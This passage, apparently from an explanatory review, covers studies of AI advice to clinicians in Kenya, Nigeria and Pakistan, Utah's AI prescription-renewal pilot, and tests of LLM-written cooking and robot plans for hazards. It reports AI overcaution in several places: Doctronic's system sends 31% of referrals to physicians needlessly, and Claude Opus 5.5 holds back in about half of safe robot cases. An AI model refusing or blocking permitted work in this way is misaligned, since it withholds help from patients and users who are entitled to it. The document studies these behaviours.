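The best-supported explanation for the inconclusive result is that few treatments failed. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, which would be a very large effect for advice that officers could ignore. They estimated 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. Bilal Mateen, one of the investigators, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients.

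There is also good evidence that most patients recover whether or not their treatment was right. In the first study, physicians found treatment errors in more than half of visits without the tool, yet only about 4% of the patients reached by phone eight days later were not feeling better. Some of those errors were probably in the notes rather than the treatment, and others, such as an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold, would not have slowed recovery. In the trial, about 60% of patients had a fever or an infection, and many such illnesses pass without treatment.

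An outcome measure based on whether patients seek more care can make poor prescribing look successful. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Patients given inappropriate medicines may have been satisfied because they got the medicine they wanted.

A follow-up of 14 days would miss some benefits. In one case, an officer thought a four-month-old boy had a cold, but a yellow alert about his heart rate led her to listen to his heart. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Finding it early could matter for the rest of his life without affecting the two-week result. A longer follow-up would not have revealed a benefit for high blood pressure, though, because officers with the tool did not diagnose or treat it more often.

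Officers also left much of the advice unused. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated the model's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 and somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the panel considered their decision unjustified in 716. At least 521 of those unjustified decisions involved advice that the officer didn't fully follow, because officers followed it fully in only 195 cases.

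Better uptake might therefore have increased the tool's effect. In the first study, the reduction in treatment errors was 4% before Penda's campaign and 13% afterwards, but the confidence intervals overlap, and the software improved at the same time. The trial added no incentives to follow the advice. However, the review of red alerts did not test whether following more of them would have prevented treatment failures. A newer model might give better advice, but officers would still have to act on it.

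The comparison group may also have benefited from the tool. Officers in both groups worked in the same clinics and could exchange ideas. The trial began only four days after the first study ended, so some officers in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult recently. If they had learned from its alerts, this would have reduced the difference between the groups.

### Judging the same plans by examining the patient

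All these explanations assume that care improved as much as the notes suggest. A study at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, tested that assumption more directly. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, compared plans from before and after a language model's feedback:

1. A community health worker with a three-year diploma examined the patient and drafted a plan.
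2. The model commented on the draft, and the health worker revised it.
3. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the same patient without seeing either plan.
4. The physician then rated both plans without being told which one followed the feedback.

The health workers' plans never affected the patients' care. In response to the model's feedback, the health workers changed prescriptions for 54% of the 660 patients and diagnoses for 41%. They reported that the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. The physicians who had examined the patients saw little improvement, but academic physicians who reviewed the written records of 59 of the patients saw a lot.

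| Who rated the plans | Plans with an error before feedback | Change after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| On-site physicians, 450 patients | 64% | −0.9 points (not significant) |
| On-site physicians, the 59 patients | 93% | −3.6 points (not significant) |
| Academic physicians, the 59 patients | 63% | −15.8 points |

Abaluck and colleagues chose the 59 patients because the on-site physicians had rated the original plan as very harmful or had seen a large difference in harm between the two plans. The academic physicians' result may therefore not hold for other patients. Much of the disagreement concerned high blood pressure. The academic physicians gave more credit for treating it, perhaps because they knew more about its long-term risks. The on-site physicians may have doubted that their patients would benefit from the additional treatment.

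Laboratory tests provided evidence that didn't depend on either group's opinion. Abaluck and colleagues offered tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infection to patients with relevant symptoms, even when nobody had ordered them. The feedback led health workers to drop about 30 malaria tests, nearly all of them unnecessary, and to add 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection. Only one of the added tests for each condition came back positive. For anaemia, that was 3.7% of the added tests, compared with 10.9% under broad screening, so the model was not directing tests to the right patients.

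One of the dropped malaria tests would have been positive. In that case, the health worker had received correct advice from the model to confirm a positive result before starting treatment, but removed the test from the plan and kept the medicine.

The on-site physicians were also an imperfect standard. They ordered a test for only 4 of the 49 patients who had anaemia, the same number as the health workers before feedback. But the feedback also did not improve treatment when Abaluck and colleagues judged treatment by the test results.

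The model suggested 3.8 changes per patient. GPT-5 classified 53% of them as bringing the plan closer to the physician's and 35% as moving it further away. Health workers followed 37% of the helpful suggestions and 34% of the unhelpful ones, so they barely distinguished good advice from bad.

The Kenyan results could still hold, because Penda's officers had more clinical responsibility, received graded alerts and, in the first study, were coached on how to use them. But in the Nigerian study, physicians who read the records saw a large improvement, while those who examined the patients saw almost none. The ratings of notes in Kenya are therefore weaker evidence of better care than their narrow confidence intervals suggest. The trial also found no change in prescribing, which is another reason to be cautious about the ratings.

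Part of the difficulty is that the model has only the clinician's notes. When Abaluck and colleagues gave it the physician's observations instead of the health worker's, its suggestions about tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that moved the plan away from the physician's. In Kenya, Penda investigated 12 safety reports during the first study. In three, AI Consult could not have helped because the officer had not entered the necessary details or the patient had left before care was complete.

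## Clinicians who check the model's advice

In studies in Kenya and Nigeria, clinicians accepted some of a model's harmful advice and ignored much of its sound advice. These studies do not give a reliable figure for how many of a model's errors clinicians catch, because reviewers often disagreed about which advice was wrong. Some researchers have avoided this problem by planting the errors themselves.

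### Trials with planted errors

In 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, which they report in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary reference works.

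Half of the physicians could see the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, Qazi and colleagues deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| Measure | Sound advice in all six cases | Errors in three of the six | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
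|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Right diagnosis ranked first | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The second group's results appear to be averages over all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If these physicians did as well as the others on those three, they still ranked the right diagnosis first about 62% of the time when the advice was flawed (2 × 76.1 − 90.5 ≈ 62), although some may never have looked at the advice.

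Qazi and colleagues attribute the gap to automation bias, but part of it may have arisen because the comparison group had a good answer available for every case and the other group didn't. A third group working without the model would have shown whether the errors made physicians do worse than they would have on their own.

The trial also had far more errors than a clinician would usually meet. A physician may start to distrust the model's other advice after spotting one blatant mistake in six cases, but has little reason to be suspicious after reading a hundred sound recommendations. In ordinary work, clinicians could well catch a smaller share of errors than they did in the trial.

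### Why the average can rise anyway

Bergamaschi and colleagues gave 200 of the scenarios based on *BMJ Best Practice* to nine primary care physicians with a median of 11 years' experience. Each scenario went to one physician, who wrote a plan without AI, then immediately saw a plan from Gemini 3 Flash and could revise their own. The researchers planted no errors in the model's plans, which it produced by searching the web and merging four drafts.

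The table shows how many plans followed the guidelines before and after the physicians saw the model's version. A plan counts as upgraded if it moved up at least one grade on the four-point scale.

| Setting | Scenarios | Adherent before | Adherent after | Upgraded | Downgraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care clinic | 95 | 61% | 74% | 16 | 5 |
| Emergency or general inpatient | 52 | 52% | 73% | 13 | 0 |
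| Specialist care | 53 | 30% | 60% | 22 | 1 |
| All | 200 | 50.5% | 70.0% | 51 (25.5%) | 6 (3.0%) |

The physicians gained most in specialist cases, where they knew least. Five of the six downgrades were in clinic cases, which were the most familiar, though the numbers are small. Physicians added an inappropriate test or treatment in 4.0% of scenarios, dropped a required test in 3.5%, and dropped a required treatment, consultation or follow-up in 0.5%. The count of downgrades leaves out some of these harmful changes, because some plans kept their grade or improved as a result of other, good changes.

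Bergamaschi and colleagues describe one physician who rejected the model's advice to start a thyroid hormone before a confirmatory test. They acknowledge that nobody revised a plan without AI for comparison, so reviewing a plan a second time may account for part of the gain. Their grader's preference for thorough plans may account for another part.

The study is a weak test of whether physicians catch errors, because most of the advice was good. Physicians graded model-written plans for the same 200 scenarios and accepted 158 (79%). A physician who copied the model every time would probably have done better than the 70% that the nine physicians achieved by using their judgement.

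This is possible because average accuracy depends mostly on the common case. If *q* is the share of cases with sound advice, *b* is the physician's accuracy with sound advice and *c* is their accuracy with flawed advice, then

overall accuracy = *q* × *b* + (1 − *q*) × *c*

Suppose a physician is right 70% of the time alone, 85% with sound advice and 62% with flawed advice. If 90% of the advice is sound, overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.62 ≈ 83%. That is 13 points higher than working alone, even though the physician does 8 points worse when the advice is flawed. A physician who got every case with flawed advice wrong would still be right 76.5% of the time, compared with 70% alone.

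A higher average is good for patients as a group. But it doesn't show that the human check works, because a better model raises the average even if the reviewer catches none of its errors.

### Helping reviewers notice errors

In a later trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted errors in three. One group also saw two cues:

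- a statement of how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark
- an accuracy rating for the advice on each case, with a traffic-light colour, which averaged the ratings of three models from different families

The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be small. The trial cannot separate the effects of the two cues.

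The traffic light is a verification module that reports to a physician, and it helps only if the three models detect the error. Planted errors may be unusually easy to detect, because if ChatGPT had the right answer before the researchers altered it, the other models probably have it too. When ChatGPT itself makes a mistake, the three models are more likely to make the same one, and a green light could then make the physician less careful.

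Another approach is to have clinicians commit to a judgement before they see the advice, so that they can compare the two. The nine physicians in the Google study worked this way and made few of their plans worse. Because all nine committed to a plan first, the study can't show whether the order mattered. Writing a full plan first also uses up time that the model might have saved. It would take less time for a yes-or-no decision, such as a prescription renewal.

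### Utah's automated prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic decides whether to renew patients' prescriptions. Mello (2026) argues in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that the pilot addresses a real problem. Generally, only licensed prescribers can renew a prescription, they do much of this work unpaid, and many prescriptions for chronic conditions hardly change for years.

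The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. The patient proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system matches the name and the medicine, then checks Surescripts, a network that holds dispensing records, for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, a physician takes over.
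3. It asks about the dose, the reason for the medicine, how well it works, side effects, other medicines, allergies, and recent illnesses and tests.
4. It applies clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician.
5. The pharmacy receives the approved renewal with a notice that it came from an AI system. The pharmacist can refer it to a physician.

The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the medicine and it is on a list of about 190 drugs. The list includes treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, but no controlled substances or injections. The system can't prescribe a new medicine or change a dose. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and they must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

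Physician review decreases in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

Some published accounts differ from the agreement. Fortune (2026) reported that the first phase covers 250 renewals for each group of medicines, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases. The state can amend the protocol in writing. State officials have said the system must show consistent safety before it moves to the next phase. The agreement names the measures, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but doesn't set a required score.

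A review of 250 patients can reveal common problems but not rare ones. If it found no dangerous renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 0.012), or 120 in 10,000 patients. After 1,250 patients with none, the upper limit would be 0.24%, or 24 in 10,000. Both figures assume the reviewers catch every dangerous renewal they see. Doctronic has said tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year.

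From the second phase onward, the patient may already be taking the medicine when a physician reviews the decision. In the third phase, at least 90% of renewals receive no review. Checking a sample can still reveal an error that the system makes repeatedly, but it will usually miss one that happens only once.

### Results of the first phase

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the remaining 9%. They considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and 31% overcautious.

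Out of 100 requests, that makes about 66 renewals the reviewer accepted, 6 the reviewer questioned, 19 justified referrals and 9 unnecessary ones. A second physician then reviewed the questioned renewals and accepted most of them. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

The 97% figure is generous because the second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so any wrong approval by the first went unchecked. Both physicians also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they might not have known about a new kidney disease if the patient did not mention it. As in the Nigerian study, physicians who had examined the patients might have judged differently.

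In *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to Utah's Medical Licensing Board, state officials report that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has started an independent evaluation. The agreement is encouraging for routine requests, but some of it may be automation bias if reviewers see the AI's decision before making their own. To measure this bias, the state could add test requests that a physician ought to refuse and count how many the reviewers stop.

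About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in cases of disagreement as minor to moderate at most. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. Outside testers had found that the system might be vulnerable to deliberate misuse. The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months.

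Doctronic may also use these results to change the system. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune it to approve more renewals where physicians found it overcautious. That would spare some patients a wait, but the first-phase figures would no longer describe the system in use. Mello has raised a related concern that a company can make large changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny than the original version faced.

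### The dispute over patient records

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend the pilot immediately. Its members said they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, because otherwise the patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, raised a similar objection in May.

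The state refused the next day, explaining in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a licensed physician was reviewing every decision. This answers the objection for the first phase but not for the later ones. The American College of Physicians has said that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe for independent use.

Much of the disagreement is about what information the system can get. A dispensing record shows what a pharmacy supplied, but not falling kidney function, a recent pregnancy, or that a doctor stopped the medicine last week. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concedes in its *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) that this kind of information matters most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot treats.

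They nevertheless recommended against requiring access to the patient's full record. Pharmacists and telehealth doctors already renew medicines without that access, and about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider whose record the system could use. The Office proposed that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and record why any patients decline. This is a reasonable compromise if physicians still review each renewal. It is weaker in the third phase, when a patient who declines both may get a renewal that no physician has seen.

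The same memorandum says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet it proposes that patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on the list, have a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill. For three drugs that reduce clotting, it proposes questions about bleeding before each refill, current laboratory results, and a physician visit after about 90 days. It also recommends removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms. In their later presentation to the board, officials listed the removal of one drug and better requirements for records and continuity of care.

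### Who is liable

Under the agreement, Utah's licensing division will not act against Doctronic for practising without a licence as long as the company follows the protocol. It also won't discipline a physician whose only role is named prescriber and who has no direct contact with the patient. Such a physician therefore has one less reason to check renewals closely.

Patients keep their right to sue, although Doctronic's terms of service seemed to limit it. The terms stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The state has since reported that the updated terms clarify liability.

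Doctronic says its malpractice insurance covers the AI. But Mello explained in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not settled whether the company behind an AI system bears the responsibility that a signing doctor normally has, mostly because no one has brought the question to them.

### What regulators ask of human review

A 2016 US law exempts some decision-support software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so does not have to rely primarily on it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies this condition and revised its guidance on such software in January 2026. The condition requires only that clinicians be able to check the advice, and they may still miss an error when they do.

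The exemption does not cover software that makes decisions for patients directly. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. High-risk systems include AI in medical devices that need approval from an outside body. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these rules to such devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028.

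Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since physicians' scores dropped in the 2025 trial despite the training they had received beforehand.

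## Kitchen plans for robots, and simulating each step first

Human reviewers miss some of a model's errors, and a household robot would often act without a reviewer, so it would have to notice a bad step before taking it. In March 2026, Lu and colleagues had six language models write cooking plans for SIMMER, a text-only simulated kitchen, and tested whether the models made fewer errors when they simulated each step first.

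### A kitchen made of rules

Lu and colleagues took the kitchen's 77 actions and 262 objects from recipes on two how-to websites. GPT-5.4 drafted the preconditions and effects of each action and the properties of each object, and the researchers corrected them by hand. An egg, for instance, starts raw, whole, dirty and in the fridge. Pairing each action with suitable objects gives about 46,800 combinations.

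In each of 100 tasks, the model receives the name of a dish and the full list of objects and rules. It must write the whole plan in advance, from opening the cupboard to serving the food. A program called the executor then checks the plan in two phases:

1. It goes through the steps in order. At each step it checks the preconditions, records any violation as an immediate failure, and updates its record of the kitchen. That record includes contamination, which spreads by contact.
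2. After the last step, it looks for latent failures, which are contaminated, raw or unwashed food and appliances that are still on.

The table follows a chicken dish with a salad through the executor.

| Step | Preconditions | Change in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Slice raw chicken on the board | Met | The board becomes contaminated |
| Cook the chicken | Met | The chicken is safe, but the board is still contaminated |
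| Cut vegetables on the same board | Met | The vegetables become contaminated |
| Serve the chicken and the salad | Met | None |

The plan meets every precondition, so only the second phase detects the contaminated salad. The plan would have passed if the vegetables had gone into a stew, because the executor counts contamination only if the food isn't cooked afterwards.

However, the published algorithm doesn't check that the plan produces the dish. Lu and colleagues give a cake without baking powder as an example of a latent failure, but the algorithm's final inspection wouldn't detect it. Still, they gave no credit to a planning method whose plans had only two or three steps, so they may have checked completeness in some other way.

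### How often the plans failed

The table shows how many of each model's 100 plans had no errors, and how many had at least one failure of each kind.

| Model | Error-free | Immediate | Latent | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 | 66 | 32 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 74 | 56 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 85 | 29 | 28 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 96 | 48 | 36 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1 | 99 | 46 | 34 |
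| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 99 | 52 | 45 |

Most immediate failures came from plans that violated the robot's physical limits, especially the limit of holding one object at a time. Models often had it pick up an egg while it was holding a bowl, although the prompt stated this limit. A robot with two arms could carry out some of these plans, so the low share of error-free plans partly reflects Lu and colleagues' choice of simulated robot.

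Latent failures depend less on that choice. Their most common cause was contamination spreading from one object to another. Models also left out steps that recipes rarely mention, such as washing vegetables, and steps needed once the food was ready, such as turning off the oven.

GPT-5.4 produced the most plans with latent failures, 56, but in 32 of them someone could still correct every latent failure if they caught it in time. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the fewest, 29, but 28 of those included an irreversible latent failure.

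### Simulating each step before writing it

Counterfactual foresight simulation is a set of instructions added to the prompt. Before committing to a step, the model should:

1. note the current state, such as what the robot is holding, which containers are open and which appliances are on
2. check that the step's preconditions hold
3. predict what the step will change, and whether the next step will still be possible
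4. check for hidden hazards, such as cutting vegetables on a board that has held raw meat
5. revise the step if any check fails

At the end, the model should also check that everything in the kitchen is in a safe state. It does all of this itself, whereas with a formal plan verifier, an outside program would simulate the step.

In one task, GPT-5.4's original plan had the robot handle raw bacon and then bread and parmesan without washing its hands. It also left the stove on. With foresight, the model avoided the contamination by having the robot handle the bread and parmesan before cooking the bacon and the egg. The robot also switched off the stove before serving.

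Foresight raised GPT-5.4's share of error-free plans from 13% to 54%. A prompt with worked examples of latent failures reached 32%. Lu and colleagues also tried a single pass of self-review, which reached 35%. In that pass, the model gets its finished plan back with a checklist and writes a corrected version.

| Model | Error-free, self-review | Error-free, foresight | Latent failures, self-review | Latent failures, foresight |
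|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 35 | 54 | 14 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44 | 52 | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27 | 24 | 29 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2 | 26 | 42 | 35 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1 | 1 | 39 | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 0 | 46 | 43 |

Lu and colleagues write that foresight improved all six models on every type of failure and substantially outperformed self-review on frontier models, but their results support this only in part. The average number of failures per plan fell for every model and type of failure. However, the number of plans with an immediate failure rose from 66 to 75 for Gemini 3 Flash, and the number with an irreversible failure rose from 34 to 37 for Qwen. For a robot that has to complete the whole plan, the number of plans with a failure matters more than the average.

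For GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, self-review left three or four fewer plans in 100 with latent failures than foresight did. That difference is too small to show that self-review is better, but it does show that foresight's advantage for these two models came from leaving fewer immediate failures, which a robot would notice anyway. Both methods left the same number of plans with irreversible failures, 14 for GPT-5.4 and 16 for Claude.

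### What the extra instructions contributed

The comparison for the two strongest models has a more serious problem, because their reasoning settings also changed. GPT-5.4 ran at low reasoning effort for the original plans and at high effort with foresight, and Claude Opus 4.6 used extended thinking only with foresight. Some of their improvement may therefore come simply from longer reasoning. DeepSeek's settings stayed the same, and its error-free plans rose from 1 to 26, so the foresight instructions probably do help. But it is impossible to tell from these results how much of GPT-5.4's rise from 13 to 54 came from the instructions.

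The appendix statistics don't settle the matter either. They give an average reduction of 1.48 failures per plan for GPT-5.4, while the main results imply 2.05. Either reduction would be a clear improvement, but the two figures can't describe the same set of plans.

Lu and colleagues also tested the two halves of the method separately on GPT-5.4. The table shows the average number of failures per plan.

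| Type of failure | Original prompt | With state tracking | With safety checks | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 1.75 | 0.69 | 1.57 | 0.47 |
| Latent | 1.11 | 1.13 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Irreversible | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

State tracking cut immediate failures by 61% but had no effect on latent ones. Safety checks halved latent failures, with little change in immediate ones. A model can track the knife's location perfectly and still contaminate the salad if it doesn't also track bacteria. In the arithmetic test, by contrast, the written steps defined everything the models had to track.

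The safety checks work partly because they name the hazards the executor looks for. The foresight prompt lists unwashed fruit, shared cutting boards and uncooked eggs, and the self-review checklist includes raw meat, unwashed vegetables and appliances left on. The test therefore measures how well a model acts on a reminder about known hazards, and gives little evidence of whether it would foresee an unlisted one, such as a guest's nut allergy.

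### Why feedback from the kitchen made latent failures worse

Many robot planners act one step at a time and read the result, so they don't need to predict it. Lu and colleagues tested two such methods, ReAct and Inner Monologue, with GPT-5.4. After each action, the executor reported the new state, so the model could correct a failed step.

| Method | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan | Error-free plans |
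|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan in advance | 1.75 | 1.11 | 13% |
| Inner Monologue | 0.28 | 1.91 | 15% |
| ReAct | 0.06 | 1.98 | 10% |

ReAct almost eliminated immediate failures but produced fewer error-free plans than the original prompt. Its 100 plans averaged 0.06 immediate failures each, so at most six had one. At least 84 must therefore have had a latent failure, compared with 56 for the original prompt.

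The model gets feedback about a closed fridge but not about a contaminated board. Corrections also add steps, each of which is another chance to touch something with dirty hands. In a real kitchen the model would get even less warning, because surfaces there have no written record of their state. ReAct was also about 25 times as expensive to run as foresight.

### Reviewing plans in other simulated worlds

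*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a replication. It builds a separate text simulator with 243 household tasks, in scenes with about 96 objects and 12 possible hazards each. Unlike SIMMER's published algorithm, the simulator checks that the plan achieves its goal. Safety violations include using expired food, putting metal in the microwave and leaving a cabinet open.

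Nine models wrote plans after seeing safety guidelines and two examples of safe plans. They then reviewed their plans for hazards and revised them. The table shows results for four of the models before and after the review.

| Model | Goal achieved | No hazard | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.8% → 90.1% | 79.4% → 84.8% | 76.1% → 78.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.3% → 78.6% | 60.9% → 72.4% | 53.5% → 63.8% |
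| GPT-5 mini | 79.8% → 60.9% | 60.9% → 70.0% | 53.1% → 48.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.4% → 21.9% | 58.0% → 59.1% | 18.9% → 15.3% |

Review made plans safer for eight of the nine models, but plans from all nine achieved the goal less often. The share of plans that were both safe and successful rose for four models and fell for five. For GPT-5 mini, the loss from breaking plans that had worked outweighed the gain from removing hazards.

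In CAPSafe, before the models had any guidelines or safe examples, 37.4% of Qwen3-4B's plans and the same share of Gemini 3 Pro's were hazard-free, although Qwen achieved the goal in only 30% of tasks and Gemini in 93%. A plan that accomplishes little has few chances to cause harm. This makes it more worrying that SIMMER doesn't check whether plans achieve their goal, because some of the plans that became "error-free" after self-review or foresight may have become worse at making the dish.

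Farag and colleagues also tested the models on single actions. Qwen3-32B correctly classified 92.6% of them as safe or unsafe, the best result of the nine models, yet only about half of its plans avoided every hazard. Recognising a hazard in a given action is easier than checking for one at every step while writing a 20-step plan.

How a model reviews its plan also matters. Earlier studies found that language models reviewing their own plans approved most of the faulty ones. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, got much better results by giving the model the definition of every action. They told it to check each action's preconditions and work out the resulting state. If the model found a fault, it wrote a new plan and reviewed that too. On puzzles about rearranging three to five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy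 rose from 49.8% to 89.3%. Gemma 2 27B, a weaker model, did not improve on the block puzzles.

This kind of review is close to foresight, but it happens after the model has written the plan. Working through the state step by step may therefore matter more than when the model does it. In the block puzzles, however, the prompt contains every rule that matters, whereas kitchen tasks can involve unstated ones, such as washing a cutting board.

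Newer models have since overtaken all those used in these tests. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on a related task in November 2026. The models saw images of a robot at work and had to choose a response, such as going ahead, adding precautions, recovering from a failure or calling a person. A decision counted as correct only if the model also identified the risk and proposed a workable next action. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, scoring 56.1% on single images and 61.5% on sequences of images. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8% and 57.2%.

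Many of Claude's errors were overcautious. On single images, it told the robot to go ahead in only 4.6% of the cases that called for refusal, a question or precautions, but it held back in 49.2% of the safe cases. GPT-6 Astra's proposed handling failed in 27.1% of the sequences where it had correctly decided on precautions and named the hazard. The images came from a video generator and the task is quite different from writing a recipe, so these scores can't show how the two models would do in SIMMER. They do suggest that newer models still need hazard checks.

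### Simulators for real robots

No physical robot carried out any of SIMMER's plans. On a real table, the outcome of an action often depends on details that no written rule covers, such as exactly where the gripper touches a box. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *SIMPACT*, built a physics simulator into the planning process for a robot arm:

1. Software turns a single photograph with depth information into a simulated copy of the scene. A language model that can read images, Gemini 2.5 Pro, estimates properties such as weight and friction.
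2. The model proposes ten sequences of movements, and the simulator runs each one.
3. The model studies the results and writes an improved sequence, with up to three attempts.
4. When the model judges that a simulated attempt has succeeded, the arm carries it out.

In one task, the arm had to push a carton into line without knocking it over. In simulation, pushing near the top toppled the carton, so the model chose a more stable point to push.

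With the simulator, the robot arm succeeded in 50 of 70 trials, ten for each of seven tasks. When the model had to predict the results without the simulator, the arm succeeded 10 times. Prediction worked much better in SIMMER, probably because the prompt there stated the effects of every action. For hygiene, prediction by the model has the advantage over simulation, because a physics engine leaves hygiene out unless somebody adds it.

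Some newer systems learn to predict what will happen instead of calculating it. For *Verify2Act*, Eze and Crick (2026) trained a predictor on 20,000 simulated episodes of moving coloured blocks. GPT-4o proposed three plans, the predictor estimated the outcome of each step, and a second program scored whether the final scene would meet the goal. A small robot arm using this method succeeded in 83.3% of 60 trials, compared with 53.3% when it followed GPT-4o's first plan. Each round of planning took 24 seconds instead of 3.4.

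Better plans explain only a small part of that gain. GPT-4o's first plan was correct in 93.3% of trials, so checking could have added at most about 7 of the 30 percentage points. Most of the gain came from fewer errors in grasping and placing blocks, although every method used the same movement skills. The chosen plans may have been easier to carry out, or the difference may be due to chance, since each task had only ten trials.

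The quality of the predictor matters as much as having one. When Eze and Crick substituted an older predictor, 38% of plans never passed the check, and the arm carried them out anyway. Those plans succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 59% for the plans that had passed, so the check did not help identify which plans would work.

Learned predictors are especially weak at predicting irreversible failures. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) explains that a common training method teaches them to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If a robot near an edge will either stay up or fall, the average of the two shows no fall. The planner also scores a plan by how close the robot ends to the goal, so a robot that has fallen beside its target can look close even though it can no longer get there. The study instead scores plans by how likely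 the robot is to still reach the goal and how long that would take.

Simulators also have to match the real workspace. *VPTwin* (2026) combines a simulated copy of the workspace with video prediction, and approved no bad plans in its trials. But the copy needs carefully calibrated cameras and has to be rebuilt for each task, and the simulated failures used in training don't cover every real one. *CoEnv* (2026) ran every model-written program in a simulated copy and checked it for collisions before the arms moved. It still kept a person watching, with barriers and emergency stops, and recommends that others do the same.

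### Predicting the model instead of the kitchen

Researchers also use "counterfactual" and "simulate" in a different sense, for predicting the model's own behaviour. Counterfactual simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's answers to changed inputs from its explanation of one answer. Suppose a model's answer is that dolphins swim, and its explanation is that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would expect its answer for starfish to be the same. If it isn't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about dolphins was right.

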